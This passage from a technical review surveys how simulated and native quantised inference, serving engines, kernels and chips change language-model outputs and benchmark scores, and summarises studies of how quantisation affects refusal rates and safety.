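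$$Y_{\text{int}} = (Q_X Q_W)\,s_x s_w \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{sim}} = (s_x Q_X)(s_w Q_W)$$

As noted earlier, the two agree in exact arithmetic, but on a real chip the simulation rounds the scaled values and the sums. With $Y_{\text{FP}}$ for the output of the original, unquantised layer, the two errors are

$$E_{\text{quant}} = \frac{\lVert Y_{\text{int}} - Y_{\text{FP}} \rVert}{\lVert Y_{\text{FP}} \rVert} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\lVert Y_{\text{sim}} - Y_{\text{int}} \rVert}{\lVert Y_{\text{int}} \rVert}$$

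They calculated both for nine linear layers of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, with one scale per matrix:

| Format | Quantisation error | Simulation error in FP32 | Simulation error in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | 0.68 | 0.0000002 | 0.0024 |
| W12A12 | 0.012 | 0.0000003 | 0.0023 |
| W16A16 | 0.0007 | 0.0000003 | 0.0017 |

At W8A8, the quantisation error is about 280 times the simulation error in BF16 and about three million times that in FP32. Researchers can therefore use simulation to measure the effect of 8-bit rounding on these layers almost as accurately as with native execution.

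The ratio of 280 makes the simulation look better than it would with a carefully made INT8 model. A quantisation error of 0.68 means that the output changed by 68% of its own size, which is very poor for INT8. A single scale for each matrix handles outliers poorly, and a more careful method would give a much smaller quantisation error. The simulation error in BF16 would probably stay near 0.2%, because it depends mostly on BF16's own rounding, so the ratio would be smaller.

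At W16A16, the order reverses, and the BF16 simulation error is more than twice the quantisation error. A BF16 simulation of that format therefore mostly measures BF16's own error. Simulating a format finer than BF16 requires FP32 arithmetic.

Yoon and colleagues also tried power-of-two scales. Multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the result needs no rounding. With these scales, the FP32 simulation matched the integer result exactly at W8A8 and W12A12. The BF16 simulation still had an error of about 0.0016 because BF16 rounds the output.

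These figures compare single layers with an integer reference calculation, not a serving kernel. They do not show how the small differences change over dozens of layers, where rounding the activations can enlarge them.

### Four-bit floating point on Blackwell

Chen and colleagues ran whole models both natively and in simulation. Their method, FlipQuant, divides each weight matrix into tiles and gives every tile one of two sets of 4-bit values. The tiles are large enough for a Blackwell chip to execute, so the same model can run either way.

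FlipQuant uses a version of 4-bit floating point for both weights and activations (W4A4), not INT4. One of the format's two sets of values is evenly spaced, much like symmetric INT4, but FlipQuant uses that set for a minority of weight tiles and never for activations. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about integer kernels.

The main comparison covered all 30 combinations of five models (1 to 14 billion parameters), three tile sizes and two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4. The native kernel and the simulation both ran on an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, with the same weights, tile choices and activation scales. The native kernel decoded the 4-bit codes inside the chip's multiplication units and added the products in FP32. The simulation stored the decoded weights in BF16 and ran an ordinary BF16 multiplication.

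The score was the negative log-likelihood, in nats per token, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average score. The native and simulated averages were within two standard errors of each other in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and chance alone would put one or two outside that limit. The exception was Nemotron-9B on WikiText-2, where the averages differed by 0.00104 nats per token and two standard errors came to 0.00103. This was also the largest difference, so perplexity never differed by more than about 0.10%.

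Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a GB200, a data-centre system, with all six of their models and the largest tiles. Of the 12 comparisons, 11 agreed. The exception was Phi-4 on WikiText-2, where the difference was 0.0015 nats and the limit was 0.0012.

Quantisation itself had a much larger effect. With medium-sized tiles, FlipQuant raised the perplexity of the five models by 1.8% to 9.3% over BF16. An error of 0.10% would not change conclusions about how much accuracy the format loses, but it could reverse the ranking of two nearly tied methods.

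Agreement within two standard errors limits how much simulated and native execution can differ, but doesn't prove that they are equal. Even the widest interval, for Llama 3.2 1B, rules out an average difference in perplexity of more than about 0.3%.

The same standard errors suggest that larger differences cancelled out in the average. For Llama 3.2 1B on WikiText-2, they imply that perplexity on an individual 2,048-token passage typically differed by about 1% between simulated and native execution, and that sometimes one was lower and sometimes the other. Each passage's perplexity is computed from an average over its tokens, so the differences at single tokens were probably larger still. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to small rounding errors in each layer that compound through the network.

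### INT8 on Ascend

Luo and colleagues are the only ones of the three groups to report answers that the same quantised model wrote on both paths. They took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, quantised it with SmoothQuant to W8A8 with an 8-bit cache, and ran it first in simulation and then with native INT8 multiplication kernels in vLLM's Ascend version. Each column comes from one run with the same random seed:

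| Test | BF16 | Simulated INT8 | Native INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) | 26.01 | 26.09 | 26.09 |
| AIME-120, competition mathematics | 42.5% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 93.6% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 91.1% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 52.5% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2% | 35.8% | 35.5% |
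| Average of the five tests | 63.2% | 61.9% | 61.5% |

The drop on AIME-120 is only seven problems out of 120, the same as the gap between the two BF16 results mentioned earlier for this model. Luo and colleagues also report two simulated results for this INT8 format, and their averages, 61.4% and 61.9%, differ more than the simulated and native averages in the table. The table's percentages correspond to 1,894 correct answers out of 2,405 in simulation and 1,892 on the native kernels.

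Moving to native INT8 caused no measurable loss of accuracy overall, and Luo and colleagues describe 8-bit arithmetic on the chip as stable. The table reports only one run with randomly sampled answers, so true accuracy on any single test could still have changed by a few points.

The totals also understate how many results changed. The native version got 18 more questions right across two of the tests and 20 fewer across the other three, so at least 38 questions changed between right and wrong. The true number is probably higher, because changes within a test can cancel out. This does not mean that the native kernels were worse, since random sampling can turn a tiny difference in probability into different text. But the simulated and native versions produced different answers even though their perplexity agreed to two decimal places.

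Luo and colleagues call the native path partial because it does not yet use all of the chip's low-precision operations. A more complete path would replace more of the floating-point arithmetic, and its results could differ more from the simulation's.

Luo and colleagues' 4-bit results show that simulated scores can also depend on the chip, because a simulation still uses the chip's floating-point kernels. In simulation with identical FlatQuant settings at W4A4, Llama 3 8B scored 42 points lower on Ascend than on another accelerator. That gap is far larger than any difference between simulation and native execution in these studies. Luo and colleagues found that an extreme error in a single layer could be enough to ruin the whole model.

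The failure began while the software was learning the quantisation scales, so the two chips ended up with different quantised models. We can infer little from it about how faithfully a simulation runs a finished model, but it is evidence that simulated results can depend on the machine as well as the number format.

### When the deployed computation is a different one

The evidence that simulation gives misleading results is weak when simulated and native execution use the same quantised values, but much stronger when the deployed system performs a different computation from the one simulated.

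Chen and colleagues tested IF4, which is meant to improve on NVFP4, NVIDIA's standard 4-bit format. In simulation, IF4 chooses a set of values for every 16 weights, and Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 15.34 on WikiText-2, compared with 15.54 for NVFP4. When they made the choice once per tile of 16 by 64 weights, which Blackwell instructions can handle, IF4's perplexity rose to 16.03, worse than NVFP4's. This 4.5% increase is about 45 times the largest gap between simulated and native perplexity on the RTX PRO 6000.

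The coarse version was also simulated, and it still let the activations switch every 16 values, so the real gap might be wider. Chen and colleagues clearly state that IF4 needs new hardware, but a reader who takes the simulated figure as a forecast for today's chips would choose the wrong format.

Yoon and colleagues found a far larger effect. A zero-knowledge proof system can't easily compute functions such as an inverse square root, so it looks the answers up in a table. When the researchers simulated only the linear layers at W16A16, most models stayed close to their original perplexity. When they added lookup tables with 65,536 entries for the remaining functions, GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 hardly changed, but perplexity rose about 1,100-fold for Llama 3.1 8B and 1,500-fold for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

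One function in the normalisation steps caused the abnormal perplexity. At one such step in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the function's inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the table's entries were almost exactly 1 apart. Two thirds of the inputs were so small that the nearest entry was the one for zero. Increasing the number of entries 256-fold for that function alone returned perplexity to normal.

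Ordinary inference engines compute normalisation in floating point, so they would not fail in this way. But any simulation can reproduce the steps it covers almost perfectly and still omit the step that breaks the model. Nagel and colleagues' warning, mentioned earlier, about layers that a simulation leaves unquantised makes a similar point. Testing on small models would not have caught this failure.

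Simulation can also make a quantised model look worse than it is. An engine may load a W8A8 file on a chip without INT8 units and leave the activations at 16 bits. A W8A8 simulation would then round activations that the deployed system leaves unrounded.

Researchers can reduce these mismatches by checking the quantised values before comparing scores. Chen and colleagues rewrote IF4 from its published code and confirmed that their version matched the published code bit for bit in its choices, codes, scales and recovered values on 11 weight matrices from Llama 3.1 8B. For their own method, they read the weights back through the native kernel and found that the chip had decoded every one in the intended format. Such checks establish that both paths start from the same numbers, but the cache, attention kernels and engine settings need separate checks.

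### Individual answers and refusals

A close match in perplexity is weak evidence that a model will write the same reply. A perplexity test gives the model the real text at every step, so it doesn't measure how one changed token can alter the rest of a reply in a chat.

Suppose that the simulation gives the correct next token a probability of 51% and its rival 49%, while the native kernel gives the reverse. The loss at that position rises by 0.04 nats, which is only 0.00002 nats when averaged over a passage of 2,048 tokens. That is about a fiftieth of the largest difference that Chen and colleagues measured on the RTX PRO 6000, and an opposite swap elsewhere in the passage would cancel it. But if one token began a refusal and the other a compliant answer, a model using greedy decoding would refuse on one path and comply on the other.

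Yoon and colleagues tested five models and found that W12A12 preserved the probabilities of individual tokens less well than W16A16 did. They warn that a format can change these probabilities even when perplexity looks acceptable. This matters to them because an auditor may want a proof about the probabilities as well as the final text.

None of the three studies that tested both kinds of arithmetic measured refusals, jailbreaks, bias or deception. Bouguerra and colleagues ran tests closer to safety questions, but almost entirely in simulation. One test used photographs of animals and measured how much accuracy fell when the background was misleading. Simple post-training quantisation widened that relative drop by 2.6 percentage points at W8A8 and by 12.5 points at W4A8. These are averages over many images, and the evidence from Blackwell and Ascend suggests that native kernels would give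 similar figures if they quantised the same values. However, the models only classify images, so the tests could not measure refusals.

The same argument might hold for an overall refusal rate. If the differences between the two paths push borderline prompts in both directions equally often, the rate stays about the same while individual verdicts change. But they may not balance out. In the earlier results on rounding error, fixed errors shifted refusals in one direction in some models, even though random errors of the same size did not. There appears to be no published refusal test that ran the same quantised model on both paths, so it is unknown whether the gap between simulated and native arithmetic also shifts refusals in one direction.

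## Same weights on different engines, kernels and chips

Two machines can load the same weights file and produce different answers because their software or chips do the arithmetic differently. The experiments in this section keep the weights fixed and change only the software or chip that runs them. Most used 16-bit models, so quantisation did not affect their results. The main exceptions are a study of INT8 kernels and a study of llama.cpp's quantised formats.

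### One INT8 model on two kernels

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) swapped one kernel in vLLM and kept the weights, prompts, chip and settings the same. One kernel comes from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, and the other is written in Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels. An engine normally chooses between such kernels when it loads a model, and it records the choice only in a debugging log.

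The models were W8A8 versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Chen ran them on an RTX 4090 with greedy decoding, using passages of Wikipedia text as prompts, and counted how many continuations matched token for token:

| Comparison | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kernel before and after a restart | 8 of 8 | Not tested |
| CUTLASS and Triton, 64 tokens | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 |
| CUTLASS and Triton, 256 tokens | 0 of 64 | Not tested |
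| CUTLASS and Triton, scales changed to powers of two | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 |

Each kernel reproduced its own text exactly after a restart, so neither behaves randomly. But the two kernels' outputs never matched until Chen changed the scales.

Chen recorded the integer codes that enter each linear layer and gave the same codes to both kernels to find where their outputs diverge. INT8 sums are exact in any order unless the accumulator overflows, and the largest sum in the smaller model was 2,374,517, about 900 times below the 32-bit limit. FP32 can represent an integer of that size exactly, so converting the total to floating point adds no error. The difference must therefore arise afterwards, when the kernel multiplies the total by the activation and weight scales and rounds the result to BF16.

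Kernels can do these two multiplications in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, the integer total is 345 and the scales are 0.0315 and 0.0117. Multiplying the total by the first scale gives 10.8675, which rounds to 10.9, and multiplying that by the second scale gives 0.128. Multiplying the scales together first gives 0.000369, and multiplying that by the total gives 0.127.

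With the models' real scales, the two kernels returned different outputs in 188 of the smaller model's 196 layers and 242 of the larger model's 252. About five output values in a million differed, none by more than one step between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Multiplying by a power of two normally needs no rounding, so the order of multiplication cannot matter. When Chen set the scales to powers of two, all 448 layers matched bit for bit. Rounding every weight scale in the model to the nearest power of two also made the generated text identical with both kernels, which is strong evidence that the scaling step caused the divergence. Chen did not measure how much accuracy is lost by rounding the scales, so this is not yet a practical fix.

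### How a tiny INT8 difference reaches the text

The smaller model has 573,440 weight scales, one for each output of its linear layers. At a rate of five in a million, about three values therefore differ per token, and later layers can enlarge these differences.

Chen gave both versions the same text and compared their top token choices at 16,384 positions. The choices differed at 769 positions, or 4.7%. They differed at 34% of the positions in the tenth with the smallest margins, and at none where the margin was above about 9. If each token had an independent 4.7% chance of changing, about 95% of 64-token continuations should change somewhere, which roughly fits the result that all 24 did.

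Chen found a larger effect in a second comparison, without changing the kernel. Chen had vLLM generate a text one token at a time, then process the finished text in a single pass. At 8.6% of positions, the most likely token in the single pass differed from the one generated earlier. Using power-of-two scales reduced this to 2.9%, and Chen could not find the cause of the rest. The most likely token can therefore differ between a chat session and a test that scores existing text, such as a perplexity test, even on the same kernel.

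Two engines can still produce different text when their INT8 kernels match. Chen also ran the smaller model on SGLang, and its text matched vLLM's on none of the eight prompts, or on one with power-of-two scales. Engines also differ in their attention kernels and in other parts of the model that stay in floating point.

Two INT8 kernels give matching outputs far more often than two kernels that add in floating point. Chen compared two implementations of FP8 multiplication and found that 8% of outputs differed when each sum had 512 products and 53% when it had 32,768. For INT8, between two and eight outputs in a million differed, and this rate did not clearly rise with longer sums. But whether INT8 sums are exact depends on the chip. Chen cites Intel's warning that some processor instructions add pairs of INT8 products in 16 bits and clip the result if it is too large.

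Chen tested one family of models on one graphics card and did not score the answers. The experiment shows that two correct INT8 kernels can produce different text on every prompt, but it gives no evidence that either kernel's text is worse.

### Five engines running the same 16-bit models

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape and colleagues compared benchmark scores across whole engines. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in FP16 on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They used greedy decoding on one H100, sent one request at a time, formatted the prompts outside the engines and averaged each score over 12 random seeds.

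The table gives the scores, in percent, for two of the models. The first is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

| Software | GSM8K, DeepSeek distilled 7B | GPQA, DeepSeek distilled 7B | GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | GPQA, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5 | 33.3 | 90.8 | 35.9 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 31.8 | 90.5 | 38.9 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 35.9 | 90.5 | 35.4 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 27.3 | 90.8 | 37.9 |
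| SGLang | 78.2 | 31.3 | 90.5 | 34.9 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 33.8 | 90.5 | 34.8 |

The DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores differ by up to 16.60 points across the six programs, the largest gap in the main H100 tests. But four of the programs score within a quarter of a point of each other, so nearly all of the gap comes from Ollama and LMDeploy.

### Defaults that explain the largest gaps

Most of that gap comes from how the engines handle prompts and from their default settings, not from arithmetic. Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra start-of-text token before the DeepSeek model's prompt. Ollama did this even though Pape and colleagues had used the setting meant to leave the prompt unchanged. Ollama also applied a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This makes mathematics harder for the model because calculations often have to repeat the same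 numbers.

Correcting each default on its own raised GSM8K scores by these amounts:

| Correction | Model | Engine | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | DeepSeek distilled 7B | Ollama | 7.35 |
| Remove the extra start token | DeepSeek distilled 7B | LMDeploy | 4.70 |
| Remove the extra start token | Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | 8.34 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | DeepSeek distilled 7B | Ollama | 11.67 |
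| Turn off the repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | 1.67 |

Removing the token brings LMDeploy to 78.24%, the same score as llama.cpp and SGLang. For Llama on Ollama, the two gains together would raise the score from 74.30% to 84.31%, almost exactly the reference score of 84.23%. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the gains add up to 19 points, more than the gap, so the two problems must overlap.

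Qwen3 4B is a useful check because its prompt format has no start token. Its GSM8K scores differ by less than half a point across all six programs. The 16.60-point figure therefore mainly reflects hidden settings, which an evaluator can correct, and greatly overstates how much numerical differences between engines change a score.

### Numerical causes that remain

After correcting the defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences and traced them to four features of the engines:

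- Prefix caching saves the key-value cache for the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of floating-point sums. Turning it off changed the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by +3.54 points on Ollama and −0.51 on llama.cpp.
- CUDA graphs record a series of GPU operations once and replay them as a unit, which saves time. Turning them off changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points and often not at all.
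- Tie-breaking matters because two tokens can have exactly equal FP16 logits. PyTorch takes the token with the lower ID number, while LMDeploy takes whichever one its parallel threads happen to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points.
- Accumulator precision differs because llama.cpp and Ollama add up intermediate products in FP32, which rounds differently from pure FP16 arithmetic.

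This test used 198 GPQA questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven correct answers. A model that gets only a third of them right could easily gain or lose seven when its answers change for no systematic reason. None of the four features consistently raised or lowered scores.

Scores also vary within a single engine. On vLLM, the GPQA score of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model had a standard deviation of 2.56 points over the 12 seeds, even with greedy decoding. The gap between engines for that model and test was 3.45 points.

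Total scores don't show how many answers changed. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference's on 27% of GSM8K questions, although this figure includes the effect of the two defaults. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between engines. When Pape and colleagues repeated the comparison on L40 cards, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 points, so the problem is not specific to the H100.

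### Changing one component at a time

Wu and Xu separated the effects of precision, engine, attention and batch size. They ran 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each answer. Here, "average change in probability" means total variation, as defined earlier.

| What changed | Average change in probability | Prompts with a different top token |
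|---|---|---|
| Fused to unfused attention, in FP32 | 0.0003% | 0 of 500 |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.12% | 3 of 500 |
| FP32 to BF16 | 1.0% | 9 of 500 |
| Transformers to vLLM, in BF16 | 1.2% | 5 of 500 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 1.1% | 5 of 500 |
| BF16 weights to simulated FP8 weights | 3.6% | 18 of 500 |
| Fused to unfused attention, in BF16 | 7.2% | 40 of 500 |

The largest change came from switching between unfused and fused attention in BF16, which changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts, twice as many as rounding the weights to 8 bits did. An unfused implementation computes the table of attention scores, rounds it to BF16, and then multiplies it by the next matrix. A fused kernel does both steps at once and keeps the intermediate values in FP32. This difference matters most if evaluators test a model on unfused research code, since serving engines normally use fused attention.

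Changing either the engine or the batch size changed the top token on 1.0% of prompts and moved the probabilities about as far as going from FP32 to BF16 did. This makes sense because both changes replace one set of BF16 rounding errors with another. Counts of five and nine prompts are too small to rank the three changes.

In the FP16 and BF16 tests with fused attention, the top token changed only among the 39 of the 500 prompts with margins below 0.25. On those 39 prompts, BF16 changed between 15% and 23% of top tokens relative to FP32.

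These figures cover only the first token. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma switched between two fused attention kernels inside vLLM, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and compared whole answers to 256 GSM8K questions. Qwen3-8B's text differed on 55% of the questions. Repeated runs with the same kernel differed on less than 1%, so the switch caused almost all of the change. The same switch changed 39% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 43% from Mistral-7B. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one kernel and 92.6% with the other, but this gap of six questions is too small to show that either kernel is more accurate. The weights were probably 16-bit, because Verma names the ordinary releases of these models, not the AWQ versions tested elsewhere in the book.

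### Different chips and batch sizes

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 hardware set-ups, using two or four NVIDIA L40S or A100 cards and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used vLLM with greedy decoding throughout, which in principle should make each model give the same answers every time. Across the set-ups, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Its BF16 answers to a single question typically varied in length by about 9,200 tokens.

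The accuracy figure of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three questions, because the test has only 30. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two models that do not write out long reasoning stayed within two points on every test. The experiment shows that hardware and batching together can change results, but not how much of the change comes from the type of card, because the spread covers all three changes at once.

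*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the chip. Three BF16 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters ran on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with the same software and seeds. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, the greedy text differed between at least two of the chips. On a single chip, changing the seed altered which requests shared a batch, and up to 25% of pairs of answers differed. These figures are not strictly comparable, because three chips give more chances for a mismatch than one pair of runs.

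The chips give different results because the software selects a different matrix kernel for each one, and because each generation's matrix units (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores) round intermediate sums differently, in ways that NVIDIA does not document. Switching chips shifted the margin between the top two tokens by a median of 0.063. About 1% of positions had margins below 0.1, so a long answer is likely to contain at least one token that such a shift can change.

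Cooper and colleagues also found a hidden prompt change that looked like a hardware effect. Llama 3.2's standard prompt format includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. This alone changed up to 37.6% of the comparisons between chips, until the team held the date constant.

Batching may matter more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical change could send a token to a different sub-network. Verma ran one prompt in five batch settings and repeated this five times. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, always produced the same text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, produced two versions, and gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, produced three or four. Because Verma used only one prompt and did not record which sub-networks each token went through, the results only suggest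 a difference between the two kinds of model.

### Prefix caching and 4-bit weights

Prefix caching is hard to give up because it can save so much time. In one of Verma's tests, 40 requests shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens, and caching made them 5.4 to 8.3 times as fast. To see what it does to answers, Verma ran 1,000 GSM8K questions per model with the cache off and then on:

| Model | Different text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
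|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

Caching changed the wording of a third to a half of the answers, but only about 2% to 5% switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy changed by less than it normally varies between sets of 200 questions. This is reassuring for school mathematics, where many differently worded solutions lead to the same number, but it is weaker evidence for tasks in which one early token determines the outcome.

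*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) adds quantisation to this comparison by running Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp at several precisions and measuring how often switching the cache on changed the course of a test episode. With default production settings, this happened in 36.2% of 80 episodes with 16-bit weights. The share rose to 61.3% in Q8_0, llama.cpp's 8-bit format, and 75.0% in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. It was similar in a 3-bit format, at 77.5%.

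A more controlled version of the experiment restarted the server before each pass and repeated the comparison ten times. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights raised divergence by 22.1 points (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 34.4), and going from 8-bit to 4-bit raised it by another 23.0 points (11.9 to 34.4). The intervals are wide, but both increases appeared in all ten repetitions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

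Quantisation made the model more sensitive to the cache but did not cause the divergence, since more than a third of episodes already diverged with 16-bit weights. The effects of rounding the weights and of the serving software are therefore not additive. An evaluator who measures how much caching changes a 16-bit model could greatly underestimate how much it changes a 4-bit version.

*Same Request, Different Answer* attributes the effect to how llama.cpp's kernels compute with quantised weights. The effect may therefore be weaker or absent for AWQ and GPTQ files on vLLM, which use different kernels. The experiment used only one model and measured whether episodes changed, not whether they became less accurate or less safe.

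### Kernels that give the same answer every time

Engineers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower kernels. A batch-invariant kernel splits up each sum and adds the parts in the same way however many requests share the batch, so other users' traffic cannot change a reply. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published kernels of this kind in 2025. Cooper and colleagues report that they slow matrix multiplication by about 20%. These kernels make results repeatable on one type of chip, but results can still differ between types.

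Cooper and colleagues also describe LLM-42, a system that generates text with ordinary fast kernels, periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation, and rolls the text back if the two disagree. It checks only requests that need repeatable answers, so other requests avoid the extra computation.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast reduces differences between chips by storing weights in BF16 but converting them to the more precise FP32 for every calculation. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of problems whose output text differed between chips to at most 0.51%. Some differences remain because each chip still adds numbers in its own order. The extra precision makes these differences smaller, so fewer token choices are close enough to flip, but a few always can be. LayerCast is also slow because it writes a full FP32 copy of the weights to memory and reads it back at every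 step, which doubles the data each multiplication reads.

Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, makes every chip perform the same additions in the same order. It follows four rules:

1. The kernel reads BF16 weights and expands them to FP32 inside the chip, without writing a full-size copy to memory.
2. It avoids tensor cores and uses the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, which follow a published standard and return the same bits on every generation.
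3. The size of the matrices alone determines how the kernel splits the work. Engineers usually let software time several options on each chip and keep the fastest, which gives different kernels on different chips.
4. The kernel adds partial totals in a fixed order, not in the order in which they finish.

The linear layers gave bit-for-bit identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven matrix tests. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, every response was also identical on all three chips. The exception was one GSM8K problem for Qwen3-4B, where an ordinary attention kernel on the H100 broke a near-tie differently, though the final answer did not change.

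ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. But LayerCast is already slow, and ordinary BF16 serving uses the tensor cores that ReproFuse avoids, so a provider would have to measure the slowdown against its own system. Smaller concessions can also slow serving substantially. Verma found that turning off CUDA graphs reduced Qwen3-8B's throughput by 38% in one benchmark.

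ReproFuse does not yet cover quantised models, since Cooper and colleagues built and tested it for 16-bit and 32-bit weights. They point out that engineers tune fast INT4 kernels separately for each chip and run them on tensor cores, which is the opposite of what ReproFuse requires. INT8 should be easier because its integer sums already match. Two W8A8 kernels that receive the same codes only need to apply the scales in the same order and round the same way. That would make the linear layers agree without slower addition, although attention and the other floating-point parts would still need their own fixed kernels.

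## Safety tests of quantised models

Most safety tests of quantised models compare a 16-bit original with its 8-bit or 4-bit versions on the same prompts. With 8-bit weights, refusal rates have seldom moved by more than two or three percentage points. With 4-bit weights, the results range from no change to a 68-point drop in the refusal rate, and some 4-bit models refuse more often than the original. Most of the tested models have eight billion parameters or fewer, so the results are a weaker guide to the largest models in use.

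### Refusal with 8-bit weights

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in FP16 and in INT8 and INT4 versions made with GPTQ. They broadly recommend INT8 for clinical use. They tested refusals with MedSafetyBench, a set of 450 harmful medical requests, and used a program to search each reply for typical refusal phrases.

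The percentages in this study are relative changes, not percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 45% would appear as −10%. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused 10.2% of requests in FP16 and 10.0% in INT8. The paper reports this difference of one reply in 450 as −2.2%.

Twagirayezu and Mitra call INT8 universally safe, with a maximum loss of 1.9%, but that figure covers only their multiple-choice tests. On HealthBench, which scores written answers to health questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.5% in INT8. Qwen2.5-7B lost 9.4% on the conversations about emergencies, but this is weak evidence of a real loss because there were only 19 such conversations and each model graded its own answers.

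Other tests also found little change in safety behaviour with INT8. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested llama.cpp's 8-bit format on four models and found that refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points. Kaya tested three small chat models and found that 8-bit quantisation changed the rate of harmful replies by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, with every confidence interval including zero.

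These tests mainly cover 8-bit weights. The GPTQ models in the clinical study used 16-bit activations, so the study's recommendation does not extend to W8A8, which uses 8 bits for both weights and activations.

### Refusal with 4-bit weights

Meditron-7B also had the largest relative loss of refusals in the clinical study, at 28.3%. Its refusals fell from 46 (a rate of 10.2%) to 33 (7.3%) in INT4. Meditron-7B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, so its result is weak evidence about whether quantisation damages safety training.

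Qwen2.5-7B is a better example because its developer did train it to follow instructions. It refused 37.3% of requests in FP16 and 30.7% in INT4, a loss of 30 refusals that the paper reports as 17.8%. If the two rates came from separate samples of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

This gives 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so its loss is about 2.1 standard errors. Meditron's loss is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. As with the accuracy tests, a paired count of the prompts that changed would be more precise.

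Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate was a relative 5.6% higher in INT4, though Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect an error in their phrase search. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between bit widths, ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% in FP16.

The best 4-bit method can also depend on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 difficult questions to two models and had a third, Gemma 2 27B, judge whether each answer was safe. The judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The table gives the share of safe answers:

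| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK leaves some of the most sensitive parts of each matrix unquantised. It was the safest of the three methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, while AWQ beat it by almost seven points on Mistral. The gap between AWQ and QUIK is more than three standard errors in both models, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. (QuIP# rounds groups of weights to entries in a table and is not an integer format.)

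### Quality scores as a guide to refusal

Kadadekar asked whether developers can skip safety tests if a quantised model still writes good answers. He compared six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in up to nine formats each, 51 combinations in all. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks.

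He then looked for versions whose quality had risen, or fallen by no more than two points, while refusal had dropped by at least ten. There were nine, and seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions:

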